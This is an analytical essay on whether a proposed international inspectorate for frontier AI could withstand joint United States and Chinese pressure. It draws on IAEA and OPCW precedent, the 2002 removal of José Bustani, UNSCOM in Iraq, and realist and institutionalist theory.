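# Whether an international AI inspectorate could withstand joint United States and Chinese pressure

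## What would an AI inspectorate be, and what would count as withstanding pressure?

An international inspectorate is a body with its own staff that checks whether states or companies keep to an agreement and reports what it finds. The best known are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Since about 2023, politicians, researchers and some heads of AI companies have suggested something similar for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and the large data centres that train them. As of early December 2026, no such body exists. If governments created one, the United States and China would be its most powerful members and the countries with the most to inspect. It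 is an open question whether it could report honestly on either of them, or on anyone else when both wanted a particular answer.

### How an inspectorate works

An inspectorate collects declarations, visits sites, makes findings and sometimes refers a case to another body. The IAEA is the clearest example. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member state without nuclear weapons must sign a safeguards agreement with the agency and declare its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Inspectors then visit to weigh and count material, compare it with the operator's records, fit seals and cameras, and take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work. They are looking for a gap large enough to matter, which the agency measures against a "significant quantity" of 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, roughly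 what a first bomb might take. If the material does not match the records and the state cannot explain why, the agency's director general reports to the Board of Governors, a committee of 35 member states. The board decides whether the state has broken its obligations, and it can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

That sequence ends with a finding and a decision. The finding is the inspectorate's own statement of fact, such as "Eleven kilograms of plutonium are missing from this plant." The decision, such as "This state is in breach and we are sending the matter to New York," belongs to the governing board, the committee of member states that directs the inspectorate. Governments can properly disagree about the decision, but pressure on the finding is different because a board that receives a doctored finding has no sound basis for its decision.

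The OPCW follows much the same pattern. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, governments declare any weapons stocks, old weapons plants and civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. The organisation's inspectors check the declarations on site, and an Executive Council of 41 states deals with the results. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspect site in another member's territory, which the council can stop only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. This power is formidable on paper, but no government used it in the convention's first quarter-century.

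The IAEA and the OPCW treat great powers differently. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and does not oblige them to accept safeguards. Each has voluntarily offered to let the IAEA inspect some civilian plants, which the state chooses. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts no member state, so both countries make declarations and receive inspectors, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the last declared American stocks in July 2023. An inspectorate for frontier AI would have to follow the chemical model, since exempting these two countries would leave it with little to inspect. The IAEA's long experience with great powers is therefore only partly relevant, because they have mostly supported its work and it has hardly ever had to investigate them.

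For AI, a declaration might list data centres above a certain size, the chips inside them, planned training runs and the results of safety tests. Inspectors might count chips, read power and usage logs, and repeat some tests on the model itself. They might find that the chips in one hall performed a training run three times larger than the operator declared. Nuclear inspection is an imperfect model for this work. A trained model is a file that someone can copy to another continent in an afternoon, whereas plutonium has to be physically transported. Governments have also never agreed on an AI equivalent of the significant quantity, so a state can always argue that a discrepancy was too small to count. The operators are mostly private companies with trade secrets, which gives a reluctant government a respectable reason to keep inspectors out.

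### Where things stand in December 2026

So far, Washington and Beijing have only held talks on AI. Their first dialogue took place in September 2026 during a round of trade talks in the United States, as China's commerce ministry confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-premier He Lifeng led for China and Treasury secretary Scott Bessent for the United States, according to the Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Within days, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a direct channel for AI incidents. The next round is due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

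ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both of the short official texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House writes "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council writes AI. Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

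On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement is thin, because no written statement from the talks contained it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

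The AI dialogue was due to meet separately, and UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) was still proposing that the agenda turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. As of early December, it is unclear whether the session took place and, if so, what it produced.

None of this amounts to inspection, or to the beginnings of an inspectorate. The dialogue has no independent staff, no right to visit anything and no findings to publish. In the incident channel, each government chooses what to tell the other, and neither has to inform a third party. That could still be useful in an emergency, and arms control has often started with less. But the talks run under the mechanism that also handles trade, where the two governments are negotiating tariff cuts on some $30 billion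 of goods in each direction. If an inspectorate later reported to officials who were also handling trade, they could use its findings in their bargaining.

Opinion on going further is divided, but not neatly by country. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in 2023 that he liked the idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The expert group he convened stopped short of recommending one in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, and in 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue, neither with any power to inspect. China's foreign ministry wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, a position it repeated in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), but this concerns who should make the rules and does not commit Beijing to inspections. Some middle powers (countries with enough money, markets, technology or votes to affect such a body's fate)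 have called for an agency. Among company heads, Sam Altman of OpenAI and two of his co-founders wrote in 2023 that the most advanced work would eventually need something like an IAEA, with the power to inspect. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued the same year for a panel of scientists that would inform governments but not carry out inspections. The bluntest opposition comes from the White House. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, as VOA reported. Yet in the same week he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted AI regulated on safety grounds and would work out sensible rules together, according to UDN's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*. One way to reconcile the remarks is that he objects less to having rules than to outsiders, such as an inspectorate,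 making or policing them.

### Why the United States and China matter most

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months, so the location of those chips is a fair guide to where inspectors would have to go. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that in May 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it had identified and China about 15 per cent, leaving roughly a tenth for everyone else. The estimate is rough because Epoch's data covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world total and some operators do not disclose what they own. Stanford University's *AI Index* of 2025 counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and 3 from the whole of Europe. Both sets of figures are more than a year old, and the balance between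 the United States and China may well have changed, but the figures would have to be wrong by a very large factor for a third country to rival either of them.

American policy also partly explains the division between the two. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced one that Chinese buyers could get under licence, and that few were ordering it. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened access to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing time, AsiaOne reported. Those rentals complicate inspection because a Chinese developer might train a model in Malaysia or the Gulf, on American-designed hardware, and inspectors would need a third country's consent to see the training run.

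An AI inspectorate would need money, engineers and intelligence tips from the United States and China, and probably their companies' help in building the verification tools. It would use all of this largely to check on those same two countries. A country that supplies a tenth of one per cent of the budget and hosts no large data centres can protest without much effect, but either of these two could cripple the inspectorate by paying late or failing to process inspectors' visas.

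### Five tests of withstanding pressure

"Withstand" could mean almost anything from surviving to prevailing. Five tests, in rising order of difficulty, make it more definite:

1. The body stays open. It keeps its legal mandate, a budget and enough staff to do the work.
2. It keeps access. Inspectors still reach the sites, records and models that the agreement covers, and reach them before the operator has time to tidy up.
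3. It publishes its own finding. The inspectors' account of the facts reaches all the member states, and preferably the public, in the inspectors' own words.
4. It refuses to endorse a false finding. When powerful members want its signature on something its staff know to be untrue, it withholds the signature.
5. Its finding changes what states do. Somebody stops a training run, opens a site, imposes a penalty or drops an accusation because of what the inspectors reported.

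If an inspection team found signs of an undeclared training run in a large data centre, the host government could respond in several ways. It could cut off its contribution to the budget, leaving the inspectorate struggling to stay open. It could block access by closing the building for six weeks on the pretext of a fire-safety problem. It could let the team finish and then persuade the director to keep the result in a confidential annex, or go further and demand that the inspectorate certify that it found no violation. It could also let the full report come out and carry on training, in which case the inspectors would have kept their independence but achieved very little.

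An inspectorate that passes a harder test may still fail an easier one. It can lose access because it published a finding, and it may survive for a very long time by never publishing anything awkward. Refusing to sign a false finding may be easier than publishing a true one when nobody is waiting for a verdict, because the inspectorate only has to stay silent. But inspectorates usually owe their members regular reports, so a missing certificate attracts attention. By the time someone demands a signature, powerful governments have often publicly committed themselves to the false version, so refusing to sign openly contradicts them.

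Pressure here means an attempt to change what the inspectors may see or report under an agreement still in force, by means other than evidence. It does not include member states narrowing, amending or leaving the agreement by the procedures it contains, or the governing board deciding that an accurately reported breach does not merit a penalty. Inspectors can also be wrong, and a government that disputes their measurements with better ones is helping them. The inspectors' discretion is the range of findings and actions they can choose without member states overruling them, depriving them of support or closing the inspectorate. It comes in degrees, and the same body may have plenty on a routine question and almost none on the question that both Washington and Beijing care about.

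### Three situations

How hard the tests are depends on what the two powers want, and especially on whether they want the same thing. Pressure is opposed when they don't. Suppose inspectors conclude that a Chinese company trained a model in an undeclared data centre in Guizhou. Washington wants the report published before the next board meeting, while Beijing calls the evidence an American forgery and threatens to suspend all visits. The pressure from each government is serious, but the inspectorate will have a powerful supporter whichever way it decides. If the next case is in Texas, the two governments would switch sides.

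Joint pressure removes that protection. The term covers any case in which the United States and China want the same thing from the inspectorate and act on it, even if they have not coordinated. The most likely target is a third country whose progress worries both of them. Suppose a Gulf state's national laboratory files its declarations late and in poor order, but inspectors find no forbidden training run. Neither power wants a third competitor, and both let the director know that they expect the report to describe a deliberate violation. They are demanding a finding that the evidence does not support, so the inspectorate has to pass the fourth test against the two members it most needs to keep. The accused state at least has good reason to protest loudly, and so may others that fear they are next.

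The remaining situation is mutual silence, a form of joint pressure in which the two inspected powers agree, openly or tacitly, not to expose each other's violations. Suppose each has run a training project above the agreed limit, and each knows about the other's from its own intelligence services. Inspectors notice unexplained power consumption at sites in both countries, and the two delegations separately suggest that the annual report attribute it to faulty meters. No government that knows all the facts wants them disclosed, and no third country stands accused, so there may be nobody to complain. Outsiders would have trouble telling this case from one in which both powers had kept to the limit, because the published report would look the same.

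## Why do realists expect an inspectorate to reflect great-power interests?

Realism in international relations is the view that states act mainly on power and fear of one another, and that the organisations they set up make little difference. Realists would expect an AI inspectorate to stay open and carry out routine visits for as long as the United States and China found it useful, but to fail once its findings concerned something either government regarded as vital.

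### The argument from power

The best-known statement of the case is *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95) by John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago. He assumes that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises, that every state has some means of hurting others, that no state can be certain of another's intentions, that states want above all to survive, and that they think strategically about how to do it. He concludes that such states fear one another, rely on themselves and try to gain power relative to their rivals.

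Mearsheimer argues that cooperation is hard because each government worries that the other side will cheat, and that even a deal both sides keep will leave the other further ahead. Institutions, which he defines as sets of rules about how states should cooperate and compete, cannot remove either worry by force because they depend on their members to carry out the rules. The strongest states therefore write the rules and follow them only while the rules serve their interests. In his view, institutions mostly reflect who holds power and have almost no effect of their own. For example, he credits the long peace in Cold War Europe to the balance between the two superpowers and treats NATO as a product of that balance.

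Inspection is awkward for this argument because it is the standard remedy for cheating. Mearsheimer's opponents, the liberal institutionalists, held that institutions help rivals cooperate by giving them reliable information about who is keeping the rules. He replied that they had dealt with cheating but neglected relative gains. His reply fits AI fairly well, since even if perfect inspectors could show that nobody had exceeded a cap on training runs, China might still reject the cap because it froze an American lead in chips. That is a reason to expect no agreement, or a weak one, but it tells us little about what inspectors will report once an agreement exists. To explain that, realists must also argue that the inspectorate depends on the same states it would have to accuse. If it catches the United States in a violation, only China can impose a serious penalty, and if it catches China,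 only the United States can.

Randall Stone, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, describes how that dependence might work in practice. His *Controlling Institutions* (2011) covers the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Trade Organization and the European Union, and gives institutions more credit than Mearsheimer does. Stone argues that such bodies run on both formal and informal rules. The formal rules, such as voting shares and procedures, give weaker members more influence than their strength alone would, and everyone follows them in ordinary times. The informal rules let the strongest state intervene to get its way when its vital interests are at stake. Weaker members accept this because the strongest state could otherwise leave or act alone, and the organisation would be worth much less without it. The strongest state usually holds back because each intervention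 reduces the organisation's legitimacy somewhat, and members who see too many interventions stop cooperating.

The IMF's loan to South Korea in late 1997 shows how a powerful state can press its interests outside an institution's formal procedures. While the Fund's team negotiated in Seoul, David Lipton, a senior US Treasury official, stayed in the same hotel and pressed for the terms Washington wanted. The United States held less than a fifth of the IMF's votes, and no rule gave him a place in the talks. The IMF's board then approved the loan in the ordinary way, so the vote alone would not reveal Lipton's role.

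For an inspectorate, Stone's model would predict honest reports on hundreds of routine visits and interference in the two or three cases that matter most. A long clean record would therefore be poor evidence of how the inspectors would behave in a crisis. The model is simplest, however, with one dominant state. When there are two rivals, each has to worry that the other will intervene, unless they want the same thing.

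### The selection argument

Realists can also argue that an inspectorate's record may overstate its independence, because governments decide what to ask of it and may only hand over questions whose answers they can live with. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar point about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that states keep most of their treaties largely because most treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway. The IAEA has reported unwelcome facts about North Korea and Iran, but the United States wanted those facts reported. Nobody has asked the agency to look for secret weapons work in Nevada or Xinjiang. Similarly, if member states choose a director who already shares their views, they may never need to pressure him.

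This argument can easily become unfalsifiable if inspectors' obedience is taken as proof that powerful members control them, and their defiance as proof only that those members didn't mind. To test it fairly, researchers have to use separate evidence, such as a cable, a vote or a threat to the budget, to establish what a powerful member wanted before they look at what the inspectors did.

### The means of pressure

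A government that wants a different finding can do any of the following, several of which need not leave a trace in the published report.

- It can remove the head of the inspectorate or block a second term. The United States organised the removal of the OPCW's head in 2002.
- It can play on the head's career hopes. A director who wants a bigger job afterwards has reason not to offend the governments that will fill it.
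- It can withhold its dues or pay them late. Staff and travel take up much of an inspectorate's budget, so a shortage of cash soon means fewer inspections.
- It can ration intelligence. Inspectors often learn about undeclared sites from a member's spies, who can pass on tips about a rival and keep quiet about a friend.
- It can restrict access, refuse visas or object to particular inspectors. An American law of 1998 lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on national security grounds, and it forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.
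- It can impose sanctions on staff, as the United States has done to judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court.
- It can threaten to withdraw from the agreement unless a report changes.

Dues give the two powers nearly equal leverage. For 2025 to 2027, the United States' share of the UN's regular budget is 22 per cent and China's is 20.004 per cent, or 42.004 per cent together, according to the UN's *Effective rates of assessment for peacekeeping operations*. The American share is the maximum the UN General Assembly allows. China's rose by 4.75 points in one revision, passing 20 per cent for the first time (The Japan Times, 2024). The proportions are similar at the IAEA, which derived its 2026 rates from the UN's. The United States has long paid about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, and China's UN rate implies a little under a fifth, so together they probably pay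 around 44 per cent.

The United States and China have both shown how much disruption late payment can cause. The United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025, and its unpaid dues rose to nearly $2.2 billion, according to the Better World Campaign, which lobbies for American support of the UN. China paid in full that year, but the UN didn't announce the payment until 30 October, according to Global Issues' *The Biggest Single Contributor to the UN Budget is also the Biggest* (2025). Neither government was trying to change an inspector's report, but a director whose payroll depends on such members knows the risk of offending them without hearing an explicit threat. The director also can't count on one power to replace the other's money. China resisted a planned rise in dues at the World Health Organization while the United States was leaving, according to Health Policy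 Watch's *China’s 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today*.

Voluntary payments are even easier to withhold, because a donor who stops them breaks no rule. The IAEA has relied on them more as governments have held down its regular budget. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* describes the United States as a longstanding major donor and China as an increasingly significant one, and warns that donors can gain disproportionate influence.

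### A chief inspector seeking another job

Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who has led the IAEA since 2019, has spent the past year running for UN secretary-general. Argentina nominated him on 26 November 2025, according to Security Council Report (2026), a group that follows the Council's work. The General Assembly appoints the secretary-general, but only on the Security Council's recommendation, which requires nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Grossi has therefore needed both Washington and Beijing at least not to oppose him, while his agency was reporting on Iran, on which the two disagree.

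As of 4 December 2026 the Council had chosen nobody, and Grossi was losing ground. In the ninth informal poll, on 20 November, eight members encouraged his candidacy and six discouraged it, including three of the five permanent members, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grynspan tops UN SG straw poll, two permanent members vote against* (2026). Ten days later he had seven votes for and eight against, and three permanent members still opposed him, according to *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general as Dec. 31 deadline* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. By then most diplomats were focusing on Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica and Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates. The ballots show whether a vote comes from a permanent member but not which one, so Grossi's three opponents may include the United States, China, both or neither.

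There is no public evidence that Grossi softened or sharpened a report to help his chances, and if he was trying to please all five permanent members, he did not do it well. But a candidate for UN secretary-general still has an incentive to please them. Nusseibeh publicly thanked China's vice foreign minister for a meeting about her candidacy, according to Cyprus Mail's *Ecuador’s Espinosa quits UN chief race as Nusseibeh gains ground* (2026). That is normal campaigning for a diplomat, but it would look very different if the candidate's inspectors were about to report on a data centre in Guizhou.

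### The removal of José Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first director-general in May 1997. Three years later, well before his first term ended, the member states renewed it by acclamation for another four years, to May 2005, with United States support. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that the United States began trying to remove him in late January 2002, at first quietly, by approaching Brazil together with Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The approach failed, and Bustani refused when the United States asked him to resign.

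Ambassador Donald Mahley put the American case to the member states on 21 April. His *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties* (Mahley 2002) accused Bustani of overspending in 2000, mishandling the shortage of money that followed, destroying staff morale and treating the Executive Council with disdain. The shortage was real, and the State Department said that the OPCW was carrying out only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year, but Mahley conceded that Bustani had not caused all of the financial trouble. Washington also complained that he had offered inspectors for the UN's work in Iraq over members' objections and had threatened punitive inspections in five countries that had protested to him, as Brugger reported.

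Mahley's most damaging evidence was two documents dated 5 April. In one, Bustani told every member's foreign minister that he would give no special treatment to the big contributors. In the other, sent only to the United States, he offered to appoint an American of Washington's choosing as his deputy if the two sides could avoid a special session. If Mahley quoted it fairly, Bustani was willing to give up some of the independence he was defending in public.

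Bustani replied that Washington wanted him out because he treated all members alike. In his speech, published in the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21* (2002), he said that one member state had tried and failed to get a copy of every inspection report, and that he had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country. He blamed the money troubles on three years of inadequate budgets. He said the external auditor had just cleared the accounts for 2001 and his critics had turned down his offer of an independent inquiry. He also defended his efforts to bring Iraq into the convention. In later years he said he was removed mainly because of Iraq, since chemical inspectors in Baghdad would have got in the way of the coming war. John Bolton, the State Department official who led the campaign against him, maintained that Bustani was removed for incompetence.

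The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, and an OPCW official told Brugger that it had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues. The threat is much blunter in *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (Mills, 2002), one person's informal note of a private meeting on 18 March. Mahley reportedly told the OPCW's American employees that Washington would pay nothing more unless Bustani went, and that it was prepared to "bring the Organization down". Bustani discussed the same threat openly, telling the member states that 6 million euros of a 12-million-euro contribution was still outstanding and asking them whether the OPCW's independence was really that cheap.

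In March, the United States asked the 41-member Executive Council to call on Bustani to resign. The motion needed 28 votes, two-thirds of all the council's members, but received only 17, with five against and 18 abstentions. The United States then requested a special session of the full membership, where dismissal required two-thirds of the votes cast, excluding abstentions. On 22 April the session dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. *Judgment No. 2232* of the Administrative Tribunal, the International Labour Organization's court for staff disputes, confirms the seven votes against. An early Acronym Institute note mistakenly gave six. *OPWC Searches For New Director-General after Bustani Dismissal* (2002), published later in the institute's journal, Disarmament Diplomacy, lists the seven as Belarus, Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia.

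The 48 states in favour were 87 per cent of those that voted for or against, but only about a third of the OPCW's 145 members. Under the council's rule, which counted every member, Washington would have needed 97 votes. If 18 of the abstainers had voted no, the motion would have failed even under the easier rule. China voted against the United States but could not block the motion, because no OPCW member has a veto.

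By 15 May the United States had paid its dues for the year in full. It is impossible to say how many governments voted out of fear for the budget. According to Disarmament Diplomacy, the British minister Ben Bradshaw told Parliament that the European Union's members shared a belief that there were serious management problems, but he would not give details. Mills reported a different reason from a month before the vote, though both may be true: the European Union had concluded that Bustani must go because Washington would not give way.

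Bustani sued, and in July 2003 the Administrative Tribunal set the dismissal aside, rejecting the OPCW's argument that the tribunal could not review the decision because it was political. The judges found the stated reasons for the dismissal extremely vague. They held that international officials would be exposed to pressure and political change if the states that appoint an organization's head could dismiss him at their discretion. Grave misconduct might justify a mid-term dismissal, they said, but only after the accused had defended himself before an independent body. Mahley had taken the opposite view the day after the vote, telling the member states that a director-general serves at their pleasure.

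The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost pay up to May 2005, 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 in costs. It did not decide whether he was a bad manager or whether Iraq was the real motive. He had not asked for his job back, and Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had already held it for a year. The OPCW had to pay the damages, so the judgment cost the United States very little.

### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

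A few years earlier, the United States had exploited another inspectorate without removing anyone. The Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) after the 1991 Gulf War to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM found and destroyed many of these weapons, but it relied on governments to do so. They lent it experts whose salaries they kept paying, the United States flew U-2 spy planes over Iraq for it, and several intelligence services passed on tips. By the mid-1990s, these services were also helping UNSCOM intercept Iraqi radio traffic to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons.

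Barton Gellman of the *Washington Post* reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraqi Military Via U.N.* (1999) that American intelligence had for about three years used UN inspection teams as cover for equipment that eavesdropped on the Iraqi military, without telling UNSCOM, the agency running the inspections. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and it was partly right.

By then UNSCOM's work in Iraq was over. Its chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, reported on 15 December 1998 that Iraq was not cooperating. The inspectors left the next day, and within hours American and British forces began four days of air strikes. Critics accused Butler of fitting his report to Washington's timetable, which he denied. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in, and a year later the Security Council replaced it with a commission that employed its own staff.

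Inspectors in data centres would face a similar suspicion. A device that can verify a training run from inside the building might also be able to copy trade secrets, or the model itself. China and the United States would each have reason to distrust a device built by the other's engineers, even if nobody had tampered with it.

### What realists still have to explain

The two cases support much of the argument. The United States removed the head of one inspectorate over the objections of China and Russia, in a way that a court later found unlawful. It also used another inspectorate for its own purposes without telling the people in charge. If it could do this alone, it would presumably find it easier with China's help, since the two countries would control more than 40 per cent of the funding and no great power would support the inspectorate's head. This inference is reasonable, but neither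 case tests it.

Neither case shows an inspectorate signing a false finding. The OPCW stayed open after Bustani left, and its inspectors kept checking the destruction of American chemical weapons for another two decades. His removal may have made his successors more cautious, but such caution leaves little evidence. Both cases also come from a period when the United States had no equal, so they are almost no guide to how China would apply pressure. And they are famous because they ended in public disputes. The record largely leaves out quiet pressure, whether inspectors gave in to it or ignored it.

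Bustani's removal is hard to reconcile with Mearsheimer's version of the theory. If institutions have almost no effect, it is odd that Washington spent three months trying to change who ran an organisation in The Hague, lost a vote and threatened the organisation's budget. Stone's account fits better, because it holds that the people who run institutions matter enough to be worth overriding. But it also assumes that a strong state can get its way when it really wants to, and the Executive Council's refusal in March 2002 suggests that this can depend on how the rules count abstentions.

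A powerful state that wants a usable finding also has to leave the inspectors some real freedom. A finding is useful to Washington only if governments that distrust Washington believe it, and they won't if they think Washington dictated it. The inspectors can then use their freedom against the state that allowed it, as UN inspectors did before the Iraq war of 2003. A realist can reply that a finding is worth little if powerful states ignore it. That may be a good answer on the fifth test, whether a finding changes what states do, but a realist who gives it concedes the third and fourth tests, which are only whether the inspectors published the truth and whether they refused to sign a falsehood.

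Mearsheimer's own reasoning suggests that joint pressure would be hard to sustain. The United States and China, each fearing the other's gains, would have to agree on what false finding the inspectorate should report, and each would have to trust the other not to expose it later. Realists who expect the two governments to jointly distort an inspectorate's findings need to explain when such rivals could trust each other that much.

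## Where could an inspectorate's own independence come from?

Mearsheimer's best-known critics, Robert Keohane and Lisa Martin, share most of his assumptions. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995), the two political scientists, both then at Harvard, even accept that states cooperate only when they have substantial interests in common. They disagree with him about information. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing has to plan for the worst, which is expensive and sometimes dangerous. An institution that gives the government more information can let it adopt a less wasteful policy. Realists have always valued spies for this reason, so they ought to value an institution that does some of the same work.

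The argument also applies to Mearsheimer's worry about relative gains, because an institution can publish what each side is getting out of a deal. If China suspected that a cap on training runs was preserving an American lead, a trusted annual count of chips in both countries would at least show how large the lead was, though it might also confirm the suspicion.

Keohane and Martin ask why governments put so much money and prestige into bodies such as NATO and the European Union if these make no difference. One possible answer, which they mention themselves, is that institutions may help to pacify a public that isn't paying close attention. An inspectorate that existed for that purpose would have little need for accurate reports.

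Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution at sea found that compliance depended on the kind of rule. Tanker crews widely ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge, but owners obeyed rules about which tanks a ship must have, because any port official could see whether the tanks were there. A limit on chips might likewise hold up better than a limit on dangerous capabilities, because a government would have less room to dispute what the inspectors found.

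Keohane and Martin claim only that institutions matter "in conjunction with power realities", and they concede that institutions would not matter at all if only two states existed and their interests conflicted perfectly. Their theory explains why Washington and Beijing might both want accurate reports about each other. It gives no reason to expect that inspectors would be protected when both want an inaccurate report about somebody else, because the strongest members then have no use for the information that justified the institution.

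*Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations* (Abbott and Snidal, 1998) identifies centralisation and independence as the two properties that make formal organisations useful to states. It acknowledges that this independence is not secure, since powerful states can restrict an organisation, ignore it or shut it down. Even so, a partly neutral organisation can do things that would be intolerable from a single state. If American officials walked through a data centre in Guizhou, China would call them spies, but it might accept international inspectors doing the same.

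### Reputation

Suppose other governments think it 50 per cent likely that a certain state is cheating. An honest inspectorate catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of the innocent. Among 200 such states, half of them guilty, it would accuse 90 cheats and 10 innocent states. An accusation therefore raises the other governments' estimate that the state is cheating from 50 to 90 per cent.

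Now suppose the audience thinks there is an even chance that powerful members control the inspectorate, and that a controlled inspectorate accuses everyone. In 100 of the 200 cases the inspectorate is honest and accuses 45 cheats and 5 innocent states. In the other 100 it is controlled and accuses all 50 cheats and all 50 innocent states. Of the 150 accusations, 95 are correct, so an accusation raises the audience's belief that a state cheated to only about 63 per cent. A government that would join sanctions if it were 75 per cent sure would join in the first situation but not in this one. It would stay out even if it put the chance of control at only one in four.

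Control therefore makes an inspectorate's accusations less useful to whoever controls it. The United States and China could dictate the accusation, but if others suspected this, it would raise belief in the accused's guilt by 13 percentage points instead of 40. The accusation would also strengthen the suspicion. Since 100 of the 150 accusations come from a controlled inspectorate, an audience that began with even odds on control should think it two-thirds likely after hearing one. Clearing the accused would weaken the suspicion, because a controlled inspectorate in this example never clears anyone. Inspectors earn their reputation mainly by reaching findings that disappoint their most powerful members, and a new inspectorate may wait years for the chance to do so.

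An inspectorate's reputation protects its findings only as long as the powerful members need others to believe them. If Washington can stop a Gulf laboratory by refusing export licences for chips, and Beijing agrees not to supply chips instead, neither needs to persuade countries such as Brazil. Reputation is also weak protection against a government in a hurry, which may be willing to sacrifice a reputation that took others 20 years to build. Even a tainted accusation raises belief from 50 to 63 per cent, which may be enough for a state that only wants a pretext. If nobody suspects that the inspectorate is controlled, a false accusation raises belief to the full 90 per cent.

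### Professional staff

Reputation gives powerful states a reason to hold back, but it doesn't explain why inspectors would resist if those states did not hold back. In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999), Barnett and Finnemore criticise realists and institutionalists for treating international organisations as tools of states. Drawing on the sociologist Max Weber, they trace the autonomy of officials to two sources. The first is the authority of impersonal rules, because an official who can cite a rule is harder to argue with than one who seems to want something. The second is expertise and control of information, because an organisation that helps states learn about one another also gains information that those states lack.

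Barnett and Finnemore's examples are mostly civilian. They argue that the World Bank shaped development policy far more than its share of aid money would suggest, because it employed so many of the recognised experts. UN peacekeeping officials work hard to show that they are not the instrument of any great power. Inspectors have authority from both expertise and impartiality, and they have also seen the inspected sites for themselves.

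A professional staff protects a finding in its early stages. Falsifying a report on a data centre would mean altering chip counts, power logs and test results that engineers from several countries had already signed, and any of those engineers could object, resign or call a journalist. The staff would probably be less able to stop a director from leaving out a true finding, which is much easier than inserting a false one.

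This defence weakens when the staff depend on their own governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids OPCW employees to seek or receive instructions from any government. But Bob Rigg, a senior editor at the OPCW who resigned over Bustani's removal, says in *The evisceration of a disarmament body* that every director of administration had been an American, that the US delegation cultivated key staff, and that no American kept a job there without the delegation's support. Rigg was angry and documents little of this, although his account fits the informal note of Mahley's private meeting with the organisation's American employees.

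An AI inspectorate would have the same problem with companies. Many engineers who understand frontier training runs work for the developers it would inspect, and it could probably hire them only for a few years at a time. An inspector who hoped to return to OpenAI or Alibaba would have a future employer to consider as well as a government.

### Outside scrutiny

Outside scrutiny means other states, courts, journalists and researchers checking both the inspectorate and anyone who pressures it. Its main use is to reveal when someone controls the inspectorate. The audience in the numerical example gives less weight to an accusation only because it suspects such control, so it needs some way to learn when to be suspicious.

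Outside scrutiny tends to come late, so it often protects the next inspection better than the current one. The press revealed the American eavesdropping through UNSCOM after the inspectors had left Iraq, and the tribunal ruled for Bustani a year after his successor had taken over. Neither inspectorate got back what it had lost, although the Security Council did give UNSCOM's replacement its own employees.

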